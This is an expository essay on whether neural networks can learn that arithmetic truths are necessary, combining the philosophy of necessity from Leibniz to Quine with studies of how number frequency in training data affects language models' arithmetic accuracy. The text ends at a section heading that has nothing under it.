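# Whether neural networks can learn that arithmetic truths hold however often they appear in training data

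## What it would mean to learn that 7 + 5 must equal 12

Neural networks learn arithmetic from examples. A large body of training text repeats "7 + 5 = 12" many times, just as it repeats "Paris is the capital of France." Both statements are true, but France could have had a different capital, while 7 + 5 could not have equaled anything but 12. Researchers have looked for traces of that difference by counting how often numbers occur in training text, corrupting the answers a network learns from, asking for sums longer than any in the training data, and examining the values inside a network as it computes. Their results bear on an older philosophical dispute about whether examples can teach anyone that something must be true.

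### Necessary and contingent truths

A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, and contingent if it could. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, treats this distinction as a question about the world. Philosophers often restate it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A necessary truth holds in all possible worlds, and a contingent truth holds in only some. For example, the French government sits in Lyon in some possible worlds, but there is no possible world where 7 + 5 makes 13. There are worlds where people write "13" for the number twelve, but only their notation is different, not their arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), it is common to hold that all mathematical truths are necessary.

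A truth can be necessary even if nobody is certain of it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, had been neither proved nor disproved when Kripke discussed it, yet whichever answer is right could not have been otherwise. People can also learn necessary truths from empirical evidence. In Kripke's example, a computing machine reports that some large number is prime. A person who trusts the report has learned a necessary truth, but from evidence about the machine and the laws of physics. So a network that learns arithmetic from examples may still have learned necessary truths. Whether it could also learn that they are necessary is a harder question, since no list of instances includes the fact that they must be true.

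The word "must" in a language model's output is poor evidence that the model has learned that 7 + 5 could not equal anything but 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Fred must have stolen the book" is a remark about the evidence, and that Fred could have left the book alone. When a model writes "the answer must be 12", the word may likewise mean only that the evidence points to 12.

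### Networks, hidden states and probes

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple fixed function. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those in the training examples. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower the loss, without anyone writing the rules of addition into the program.

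A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that can be a whole word or a fragment. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that dividing text into tokens can be awkward for numbers. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41". *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how tokens are processed in a transformer, the design behind all modern large language models. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer mixes some information from the surrounding text into each list, and a final step turns the last list into probabilities for the next token.

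A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. After a model reads "7 + 5 =", its hidden states contain whatever it has worked out about the sum, but each can be thousands of numbers long, and a person can't interpret them by looking. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a hidden state. To build a probe for truth, a researcher might record a hidden state for each of a thousand true sums and a thousand false ones, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then test it on new sums.

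### What next-word training rewards

The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, write it as an average over contexts s and the words w that follow them:

loss = average of −log p(w | s)

Here p(w | s) is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is small when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

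Suppose that 12 follows "7 + 5 =" in 95 of every 100 places where the string occurs, and that 13 follows it in the other 5. Let q be the model's probability for 12, with 1 − q left for 13. The average loss on this string is

L(q) = −0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.95/q + 0.05/(1 − q). It is zero when 0.95(1 − q) = 0.05q, which gives q = 0.95, and since the curve bends upwards everywhere, this is the minimum. The loss there is about 0.199, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability of the right answer above 0.95 increases the loss, to about 0.240 at 0.99 and to infinity at 1.

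The same holds for any string. Cross-entropy is the sum of a term that depends only on the text and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the text. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities match the proportions exactly, so the proportions are the unique best prediction. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) uses the example of the prefix "The United", which has several common continuations, and describes the model's probabilities as converging on each continuation's share of the corpus.

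Nothing in this derivation is specific to arithmetic, since every line would still hold if "Paris" replaced 12 and "Berlin" replaced 13. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) imagines a training corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin". A model that then favours "Berlin" is fulfilling its training objective. If 13 followed "7 + 5 =" in 60 cases out of 100, the best prediction would give 13 a probability of 0.60, and a model set to output its most likely token would get the sum wrong every time.

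Saunshi and colleagues stress, however, that no real model reaches the optimum, because of limits on optimisation, on data and on what a given network can express. Next-word prediction is also now only one stage of training. Keller and Eisenmann describe later stages in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, or train it to write out intermediate steps before it answers (a reasoning model). In those stages, developers are no longer training the model to match the proportions in the original text.

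### Why the proportions do not settle the matter

The result from Saunshi and colleagues covers only contexts that occur in the text. For a sum that never occurs there, perhaps 48,317 + 20,956, there are no proportions to match, so the formula sets no target. The model still produces an output, which depends on parameters that other sums have shaped, because a network uses the same parameters for every sum. For example, an adjustment that lowers the loss on 7 + 6 also shifts the prediction for 7 + 5.

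In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The researchers then resumed training from an early point, when the model solved only 17 of the 200, and left out the worked examples of other problems. The score fell to 0, whereas it rose to 148 when they instead removed the same amount of training data at random. Some of that gap may come from layout, since the worked examples had the same format as the test. The model was also accurate only within the range of numbers it had trained on. Still, the frequency of add-then-multiply problems in the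 training data could not have predicted the model's success on them, because the data contained none.

Larger models show a related pattern. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took two models from the company Cohere and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type. Although the training objective treats sums and capitals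 alike, the models appear to have picked up on the fact that sums share a procedure and capitals do not.

However, shared parameters do not guarantee that a network learns the right procedure. Lopez-Paz describes a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly and may fail on four-digit ones. It may have stored a table of sums instead of learning the carrying rule, or it may follow the correct rule for three digits and a different one beyond that, since the training objective does not constrain it on longer numbers. Similarly, in the 95-to-5 example, a network could output 0.95 and 0.05 either by storing two counts or by computing the sum and then allowing for how often people make mistakes.

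### Four properties

The question of whether a network has learned that 7 + 5 must equal 12 covers at least four properties, and a system can have one without another.

Frequency independence means that a system's accuracy on a sum does not depend on how often the sum or its numbers appeared in training. A lookup table with one entry for every pair of numbers up to 100 has this property, since it returns 12 for 7 + 5 and 151 for 83 + 68 with equal reliability, however rarely anyone writes the second sum. But it cannot answer 101 + 5, because it has no entry for that pair. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational version, a machine with a stored reply to every possible question. Millière and Buckner use it as the sceptical hypothesis that evidence about language models has to rule out.

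Generality means applying one rule correctly to unseen cases, including larger ones. A pocket calculator can do this for numbers that fit on its display, but it only produces answers. A basic calculator has no way to take "7 + 5 = 13" as a statement and mark it false, so nothing inside it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

A truth representation is an internal difference between true and false statements that remains when the statements are equally probable as text. This condition matters because true sums are usually more common than false ones, so a system that only recorded familiarity would separate most of them correctly. A program could meet the condition by checking sums by calculation and capital cities against an atlas, then setting the same internal mark for every statement that passes. The mark would separate true from false however common a sentence was. But "7 +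 5 = 12" and "Paris is the capital of France" would get the same mark, so it would not distinguish statements that must be true from those that merely happen to be.

A system has a necessity representation if it distinguishes, internally or in its behaviour, between what must be true and what merely is true. Such a system might suppose that France had moved its capital to Lyon and work out what would follow, but treat the supposition that 7 + 5 is 13 as a mistake.

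Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics*, studied a rough analogue outside arithmetic. People take "airplanes have wings" to be true because of what airplanes are, while "airplanes have passengers" just tends to be true. Six older language models separated the two kinds of statement, but the separation largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property is among the things in question. GPT-4 still separated them after that control, and GPT-3.5, which answered the same questions, barely did. The six older models are harder to compare with these two because their test was different, based on the similarity of word vectors. The distinction also falls short of necessity, since an airplane can lose its wings. The method still carries over to arithmetic, where researchers could also hold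 commonness fixed and see whether any difference is left.

A network could have some of these four properties without the others. For example, it could apply a genuine rule to numbers it has never seen and still make more errors on rare numbers, which would give it generality without full frequency independence.

### What a test can show

Each experiment below is labelled with the property it tests, because evidence for one property often does not settle whether a model has the others. Behavioural tests, which look only at answers, are best suited to frequency independence and generality, but even there a good score can mislead. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits and 36.4 per cent in English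 words. The first figure alone might suggest that the models had a general grasp of addition. Models that used more of the same internal units for English and digit problems also did better in English. This overlap helps to predict where the skill will carry over, but it does not reveal what procedure the units carry out.

Probes are useful for studying how a network represents truth and necessity, which its behaviour may not reveal. But they can find information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They argue for intervening on the network by changing a hidden state and checking whether the output changes as it should.

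A probe for necessity that separates "7 + 5 = 12" from "Paris is the capital of France" may only have detected digits. A fair test would include contingent statements about numbers, such as how many coins are in a jar, and necessary truths that contain no numerals. It would also control for probability, since people in *Shades of Zero* (2025) distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

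## Philosophical arguments over whether experience can teach necessity

Philosophers disputed whether examples can teach necessity long before anyone trained a neural network, and Kant used 7 + 5 = 12 as a test case. These philosophers disagreed about what makes a sum true and how people know it. Each answer implies a different view of what a network could learn from worked sums or from text.

### Leibniz, Hume and Kant

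In 1689 John Locke argued that the mind begins as a blank page and that all its ideas come from experience. Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704. He accepted that nobody would think of arithmetic without the senses, but he held that the senses provide only instances, and that no number of instances can establish that a general truth must hold. He pointed out that the Greeks, the Romans and every other people saw day turn into night within twenty-four hours, yet this is not a universal rule, since it fails near the North Pole. Nor is it necessary even where it has never failed, because the sun might one day cease to exist.

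Leibniz concluded that arithmetic needs proofs that do not rest on instances. He distinguished what prompts a belief from what proves it. A pile of apples might prompt a child to wonder about 7 + 5, but the proof would come from principles already in the child's mind. He argued that induction could never make people permanently sure of a universal truth unless reason also showed them that the truth was necessary. He thought other animals could not reason this way and called them "sheer empirics", creatures that rely on regularities without asking what explains them. They expect a new situation to turn out like similar earlier ones, and they go wrong when the underlying causes have changed. A network that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would be an empiric in this sense.

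Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding* (1748), divided the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. One relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty. People can discover this by thinking alone, and it would be true even if the universe contained nothing to count. The contrary of a matter of fact is always possible, since it never implies a contradiction. Hume's doubts about induction concern matters of fact. Past regularities support a prediction only if the future will resemble the past, and any argument from experience for that resemblance already assumes it.

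Although Hume was an empiricist, he did not think people learn sums by induction. On his view, experience supplies the ideas of seven, five and addition, and people can work out the sum by thinking about those ideas. A network that had acquired them would need no further data to get 12, but it would need data to learn where France's government sits. The hard part would be acquiring the ideas, and Hume's argument leaves open whether text is enough for that.

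In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant gives necessity and strict universality as the two marks of a priori knowledge, which is knowledge whose justification does not depend on experience. He argues that experience teaches that something is so, but not that it could not be otherwise. Induction gives only "comparative universality", meaning that nobody has found an exception so far. Tests of a language model can provide no more than that. If the model answers a million sums correctly, researchers know only that it made no mistakes on those sums.

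Kant, however, disagreed that 7 + 5 = 12 merely unpacks the meanings of its terms. Philosophers call a statement analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and synthetic otherwise. *Hume 2025 Lecture 3* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives "analytic" as the closest modern term for Hume's relations of ideas. Kant thought that the idea of combining 7 and 5 does not contain 12, and that people have to get there by something like counting on their fingers. He explained the necessity of the result by arguing that everything people experience has to fit forms that the mind imposes. By analogy, a network could grasp the necessity of a sum only if a structure it had before receiving any data shaped everything it processed.

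### Mill's case for induction

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that arithmetic is induction from very wide experience. In his account, "two and one are three" means that a group of three pebbles can be separated into a pair and a single pebble, and people know this because they have seen such things constantly since infancy. Mill thought numbers are always numbers of something, but because they can be numbers of anything, arithmetic seems to be about no objects in particular. He added that arithmetic depends on the units being equal, which they may not be. For example, a troy pound and an avoirdupois pound do not make two pounds of either. Mill allowed that arithmetic is exactly true where only the count matters, as in a census.

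Mill's main opponent was William Whewell, a philosopher of science at Cambridge. Whewell argued that people not only believe that three and two make five but cannot conceive of their making seven, and that experience could never produce this inability. Mill replied that what people can conceive depends on their history. When two things have always occurred together, it becomes hard and eventually impossible to think of them separately. For example, educated people had once been unable to conceive of anyone living on the far side of the Earth. Whewell himself provided Mill with a better example. He accepted that chemists had needed laborious experiments to discover that elements combine in fixed proportions, but while the discoverer was still alive, he wrote that nobody could conceive of a world where they did not.

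Mill's reply is a strong objection to inferring that something is impossible because we cannot imagine it. Hume may not have made that inference. *Hume 2025 Lecture 3* reports that he appealed about thirty times to the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, but never stated its converse. Mill's reply shows that a feeling of necessity is poor evidence that 7 + 5 could not have been 13, but it does not show that it could have been. Mill still accepted a narrower kind of necessity, by which a conclusion follows from its premises, but he thought the first premises of arithmetic were observations like any others.

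If Mill was right, unbroken association produces people's conviction that 7 + 5 must be 12, and it could produce something similar in a network, which would then lack nothing that people have. The theory also suggests a test, because the strength of an association should depend on how often two things occur together and how rarely one occurs without the other. A contingent fact that appears constantly in the training text and is never contradicted should be as hard to dislodge as a sum. If rare sums were as hard to dislodge as common ones, association between particular numbers could not be the explanation. Mill could still reply that the network had induced one general law covering both.

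### Frege's objections and the replies

Gottlob Frege attacked Mill's theory in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884), partly by ridicule. If each number's definition asserts an observed fact, he asked, what physical fact does the definition of 777,864 assert? He remarked that anyone who calculates with nine-digit numbers would deserve admiration for their knowledge of physics. He also objected that, on this theory, 2 + 1 would not be 3 if everything in the world were nailed down and nobody could separate the pebbles. Zero is another difficulty, since nobody has ever seen or touched zero pebbles. Mill's account of the number three also doesn't fit three strokes of a clock or the three tastes sweet, sour and bitter, which never make the visual impression he describes.

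Frege anticipated the reply that people observe small collections and induce a general law covering the rest, but he doubted that anyone could state the law. "Large collections can be divided" does not imply that there are collections of exactly a million things, or specify how to divide them. He also considered the suggestion that people need observations only for numbers up to about 10 and build larger ones from those. But if they can define 11 as 10 + 1 without having seen eleven things, he saw no reason they could not define 2 as 1 + 1 in the same way.

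Frege's own discussion supplies a better candidate for the law. Leibniz had tried to prove 2 + 2 = 4 from the definitions of 2, 3 and 4, and Frege noticed that the proof silently moved a pair of brackets. It needs the rule a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. With that rule, and with each number defined as the previous one plus 1, anyone can prove any sum of whole numbers. For 7 + 5 the last steps are

7 + 5 = 7 + (4 + 1) = (7 + 4) + 1 = 11 + 1 = 12

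The equation 7 + 4 = 11 follows from 7 + 3 = 10 in the same way, and so on down to 7 + 1 = 8, which defines 8. A follower of Mill can accept the whole derivation and say that people learned the bracket rule from pebbles. On that view, nobody needs to have observed 777,864 things. A network could likewise learn one rule from small sums and apply it to large ones.

Frege doubted that induction could support even the bracket rule. Induction works best on things that are alike, such as different places or animals of the same species, but numbers differ in ways that matter to arithmetic. Some are even, some are square, and each has its own place in the series. Frege compares this to drilling a hole and finding that the temperature rises steadily with depth through several kinds of rock. Nobody can infer what the layers below are like from those readings alone. Someone might object that rock layers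 are simply found, whereas adding 1 generates every number. But then the properties of numbers follow from how they are generated, and induction is unnecessary. Frege's argument is harder to answer than the joke about nine-digit sums. It also applies to a researcher who has seen a network add three-digit numbers correctly and wants to know whether it can add four-digit ones.

*The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983), by Philip Kitcher, gives the best reply to the problem of zero. It defends a version of Mill's view on which arithmetic describes operations of collecting and combining, idealised much as physicists idealise a surface as frictionless. People perform some of these operations on real objects, and an ideal agent could perform all of them, including collecting nothing. This deals with zero and with very large numbers. However, it makes arithmetic about an agent who does not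 exist, so it is less clear that people learn arithmetic truths by observation.

Two of Frege's other points bear more directly on training. He accused Mill of confusing arithmetic with its applications. If pouring 2 litres of one liquid into 5 litres of another does not produce 7 litres, the liquids have reacted, and 5 + 2 is still 7. He also argued that scientific induction needs probability theory, which needs arithmetic, so induction cannot be the foundation of arithmetic. The alternative is mere habit, which depends on the number and strength of people's impressions, and Frege thought neither should influence a judgement. A scientist, by contrast, may treat one confirmation as strong evidence and a thousand others as nearly worthless.

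Mill can answer the point about habit, because he used habit to explain why arithmetic feels necessary and the observations themselves as evidence that arithmetic is true. People also generalise successfully long before they learn any probability theory. Still, the objection applies well to a network whose answers depend on how often each sum appeared in training, since how often people have written "7 + 5 = 12" has no bearing on whether it is true.

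### Convention and entrenchment

In the 1930s some empiricists tried to accept that arithmetic is necessary without crediting the mind with special insight. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that mathematical truths are analytic and hold because of how people have decided to use symbols. Someone who counts what they take to be five pairs of objects and gets nine will conclude that they miscounted, that there were never five pairs or that an object has disappeared, but never that twice five is sometimes nine. For Ayer, the necessity of arithmetic amounts to this refusal. Arithmetic can still surprise people, because nobody sees at a glance that 91 × 79 is 7,189.

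Ayer's account suits language models unusually well, because text is a record of how people use number words. A model would not need access to pebbles or to a realm of numbers to learn a convention. But matching how often each answer appears in the text would not be enough, because a convention also determines which uses are mistakes. If the training text gives the sum of 7 and 5 as 13 in 5 per cent of cases, a model that has learned the convention should treat those cases as errors, even if it predicts that people will go on making them.

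Rudolf Carnap, in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), treated arithmetic truths as relative to a linguistic framework, a set of rules for talking about some kind of thing. Once people adopt the rules for numbers, those rules determine the sums, but choosing a framework is a practical decision. In arithmetic that wraps round at 12, 7 + 5 is 0, which does not contradict ordinary addition because the rules are different. A network could show that it had learned frameworks in Carnap's sense by switching between the two systems on request and not treating a result from one as evidence against the other.

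W. V. Quine argued in *Truth by Convention* (1936) that convention could not be the ultimate source of such truths. Because there are infinitely many logical truths, he wrote, people would have to lay them down through general conventions, but getting from a general convention to a particular case already takes logic. A similar problem arises for a network that stores the bracket rule as a sentence, because something in the network must still apply the rule to produce 12.

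In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine also denied that there is a sharp line between analytic truths and the rest. He pictured people's beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the web, people can restore consistency by changing any of several beliefs, and no belief is immune to revision. They leave arithmetic alone because so much else depends on it. Someone who adopted 7 + 5 = 13 but kept the rest of arithmetic could still derive 7 + 5 = 12, so 13 would equal 12. Subtracting 12 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number makes that number 0 as well. To avoid this, they would have to give up subtraction or the bracket rule, and much of science with it. Moving the capital of France to Lyon would require far fewer changes, such as to maps, train timetables and some laws.

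If Quine was right, networks could at most treat arithmetic and empirical truths differently by degree. Researchers could measure this by altering one of a network's answers and counting how many others had to change to restore consistency. Altering a sum should require many changes, but altering some physical laws would require almost as many. The lack of a sharp boundary would not then indicate a defect in the network, because human beliefs would not have one either.

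### The argument against networks

Leibniz's reasoning turns into a short argument that no network can learn necessity from training:

1. Training supplies a network only with instances.
2. Instances, however many, do not yield necessity.
3. So training cannot yield necessity.

The first step is true of a small network trained only on worked sums, but not in the same sense of a language model, because human text includes textbooks that state general laws, proofs that derive sums from definitions, and teachers explaining that an answer could not have been different. A defender of the premise can reply that each of these is just another string, so the model gets only instances of people discussing necessity. But a student in a classroom also gets only sounds and marks on a board, and what matters for both the student and the model is what they do with their input. Millière and Buckner use the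 term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because a low-level description of the system doesn't mention it. It would be a fallacy, for example, to conclude that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings.

Text can still provide weaker support than a proof does. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) is mainly about whether people can gain a priori knowledge from a computer's proof, but it also discusses the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. A long record of being right would give other people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but Duede and Davey do not count this as mathematical knowledge. Similarly, a model that wrote "must" only because textbooks do would be relying on authority, while a model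 that could derive 7 + 5 = 12 would have stronger grounds.

The first step also ignores what the learner contributes. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already incline it towards the shape of Hercules, though a sculptor must work to expose the figure. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about modern nativists, who hold that much of the mind is innate but often mean mechanisms for learning rather than specific knowledge. Networks have such mechanisms too, including their layers and the procedure that adjusts their weights. So even if training data contain only instances, it does not follow that a trained network contains only what was in the data.

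Philosophers disagree about whom this favours. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) describes Buckner's 2018 argument that image-recognition networks form abstractions in a way that vindicates Hume, and a 2023 reply by Childers and colleagues that the networks' built-in biases support Kant. The essay rejects the reply because empiricists can accept innate dispositions. It adds that neither conclusion would bear on the dispute about people unless networks learn as people do. That restriction is reasonable for claims about human minds, but it does not affect the question of what networks can learn. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has noted that the two camps can run experiments on that question. Researchers can keep the training data fixed and vary what they build into a network, which they cannot do with children. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024)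 cites Pearl on the rationalist side and Yann LeCun on the empiricist one.

It is less clear how much a network's structure contributes to arithmetic. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised the labels of millions of examples, even though the labels were random and followed no principle. A network that can fit arbitrary labels this easily does not have addition built into its structure. Its structure may still favour some rules over others, since it uses the same weights for every sum. But even a strong inclination towards correct addition would not show that addition is necessary, because an engineer could build in a false rule just as firmly. Bertrand Russell raised a similar objection to Kant in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), arguing that if the necessity of arithmetic came from human nature, a change in human nature could make two and two equal five. Retraining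 a network can similarly change its answers, but it does not change which answers are correct.

The second step depends on what "yield" means. Leibniz and Kant were concerned with justification, and they were right that a list of sums does not prove that the sums had to come out that way. Kripke's *Identity and Necessity* (1971) suggests one way around this. Kripke argued that people can know by philosophical reflection that some kinds of truths are necessary if true at all. Someone who trusts his computing machine about a large prime can add the general principle that arithmetical truths are never contingent and conclude that the number is necessarily prime. The argument works even though the machine did not supply the principle. The principle appears many times in a language model's training data, but what would justify the model in accepting it is a further question.

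If "yield" means "cause", the second step is much less plausible. A system can represent a truth as necessary without being justified in doing so. A child may accept from a teacher that sums could not have been different, and a student may be convinced by a faulty proof. Whewell came to regard a discovery in chemistry as necessary after learning about it from experiments, and if Mill was right, he did so because it had become familiar. Training on nothing but instances could similarly cause a network to represent truths as necessary, and they might be the wrong ones. Some theorists in linguistics likewise held that no amount of data could teach grammar to a learner with no built-in rules, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models have cast doubt on that claim. But the grammar of English could have been different, so learning it requires only getting the pattern right. Leibniz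 could grant that a network gets every sum right and still deny that it knows why the answers must be what they are.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990 for systems that contain no explicit rules. Roughly, Davies requires that one internal state causally explain a whole family of answers that fall under a rule. For addition, that would mean a shared mechanism behind many sums rather than a separate stored answer for each. Researchers can look for such a mechanism by intervening on the network. Finding one would show that the network uses a rule for addition, but not that it treats the rule as one that could not have been otherwise, or that it has any justification for doing so.

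The three-step argument therefore does not prove that networks cannot represent necessity, but it does show that a list of correct sums is not enough to justify the word "must". Much depends on how a network responds to incorrect sums. A learner that relied on association alone would come to accept 7 + 5 = 13 if it met that sum often enough and never met the correct one, whereas one that could derive 12 from rules it had learned elsewhere would have a reason to reject the examples.

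## Whether accuracy follows how often numbers occur in training text

A network that learned sums purely by association would be most accurate on the numbers that appeared most often in its training data, whereas one that applied a rule perfectly would be equally accurate on all numbers. Researchers have tested for frequency independence by comparing models' accuracy on common and rare numbers, formulas and notations.

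### Counting numbers in the Pile

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) was the first large measurement of how accuracy varies with number frequency. The researchers needed models whose training text was public, so they chose three from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English documents. They split this text at spaces and counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appeared, and how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other.

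They then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was always below 100 and among the 200 most common numbers in the Pile, and the second ran from 1 to 50. Most prompts began with between 2 and 16 solved examples. The researchers averaged the accuracy for each first number and defined a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most common 10 per cent of numbers − accuracy on the rarest 10 per cent

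Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9 per cent of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between problems with common numbers and those with rare ones. For addition, it got 88.2 per cent right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps grew to 89.9 and 21.9 points when problems were ranked instead by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. GPT-J's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher for multiplications of 24 than for multiplications of 23, a less common number in the Pile. Even the rare numbers in the test, however, occurred millions of times.

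The gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, which only requires writing a 0 after the number. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6 per cent of these conversions right. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and GPT-J got only 45.4 per cent of those right, with gaps of 50 to 72 points depending on what the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-J may have generalised in the easier task, although they may also have counted the wrong thing.

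### What else differs between common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim, and their caution is justified. Small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in ordinary text, according to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Small and round numbers are also easier to calculate with. A person working by hand would make more mistakes on 97 × 18 than on 2 × 18, however often they had seen 2 or 97. Part of the 77.6-point gap could therefore come from difficulty rather than frequency. The comparison of 24 with 23 mostly avoids this problem, but it is only one pair.

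A counting task separates frequency from size somewhat better. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked five models to count the words in lists of up to 100 words. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are more common in text than their neighbours. Size alone would not explain these jumps, since it should make a list of 30 words slightly harder to count than a list of 29. For OpenAI's GPT-4, accuracy had a rank correlation, ignoring sign, of 0.84 with the number's frequency and 0.70 with its size. For Anthropic's Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Of the five models, only Meta's Llama 3 did not follow the pattern.

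Tokenisation is another confound. A common number is more likely to have its own token, while a rare one may be split into uneven pieces, as 941 was in GPT-3. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) trained small models on a mixture of text and arithmetic and changed only how the numbers were split. With one token per digit, the models needed a median of 31 million training tokens to reach 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 205 million with the original tokenisation. Arithmetic made up 7 per cent of the training data in both cases, so how a number is split can greatly affect how much training a model needs, even when the number's frequency stays the same.

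*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models saved at many points during training. It repeated the measurement at those points, counting only the text that each model had seen so far. The correlation between frequency and accuracy emerged in the larger models. The smaller ones may have got too few sums right for a gap to show. Small numbers are common at every stage of training, so this does not separate frequency from difficulty either. Researchers would have to choose at random which numbers to make common to separate the two.

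### A common formula and a rare one

McCoy and colleagues also explain why frequency could matter for a question that has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor is how probable the answer is as text. For a perfect calculator, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A network rarely rules out every wrong answer this way. Suppose that for 23 × 18 the first factor is 6 to 4 in favour of the correct answer, 414, over 400, but 400 is three times as common in text. Multiplying the two factors gives 6 to 12, and the model answers 400. If the first factor had been 19 to 1 in favour of 414, the product would have been 19 to 3 and the model would have answered correctly. On this account, frequency matters most when the model's calculation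 is least certain.

The account also predicts that models will do better on common kinds of task. To test this in arithmetic, the researchers compared two formulas:

f(x) = (9/5)x + 32

g(x) = (7/5)x + 31

"Embers of Autoregression" tested five language models on two formulas, (9/5)x + 32 and (7/5)x + 31. The first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while the second has no particular use. Both require the same steps. For an input of 328, the answers are 622.4 and 490.2. The test used 100 whole numbers for each formula, drawn at random from 0 to 999. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well on the first formula and poorly on the second, and the difference was statistically significant for all three. Llama 3 did slightly better on the first, but the difference could have been due to chance. Gemini 1.0 did poorly on both.

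This comparison is better controlled than the one between common and rare numbers, because both formulas used inputs from the same range. The models could have memorised some conversions from weather reports, but only about 5 per cent of the numbers from 0 to 999 are plausible outdoor temperatures in Celsius. They may instead have learned a rule that works for 9/5 and 32 and little else, which would be much narrower than the rules of multiplication and addition.

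The same study found that the frequency of an input matters more when a model has to remember the answer than when it can work it out. In most of the tasks where the researchers varied how common the inputs were, accuracy changed little or not at all, but it changed a great deal when the task was to give the birthdays of public figures. A model can't deduce a birthday from a name, so it must have seen the date in training. Reversing a list of words depends much less on having seen those words before. Arithmetic ought to resemble reversing a list, but the researchers note that in the results from Razeghi and colleagues it behaved more like recalling birthdays.

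A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy was similar on the two formulas. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but disclosed how many tokens they used, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty that could show differences accuracy missed. For example, o1 formed almost every acronym correctly whether it had to use the first or the second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens for the rarer second-letter version. It used almost the same number of tokens for the two formulas.

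So o1 showed no sign of the frequency effect that GPT-4 had shown on the same arithmetic. But the test may have been too easy to reveal one. When the researchers made a sorting task harder, o1 again did better on alphabetical order than on reverse alphabetical order. They did not test o1 on harder versions of the formulas.

### The same sum in base 9

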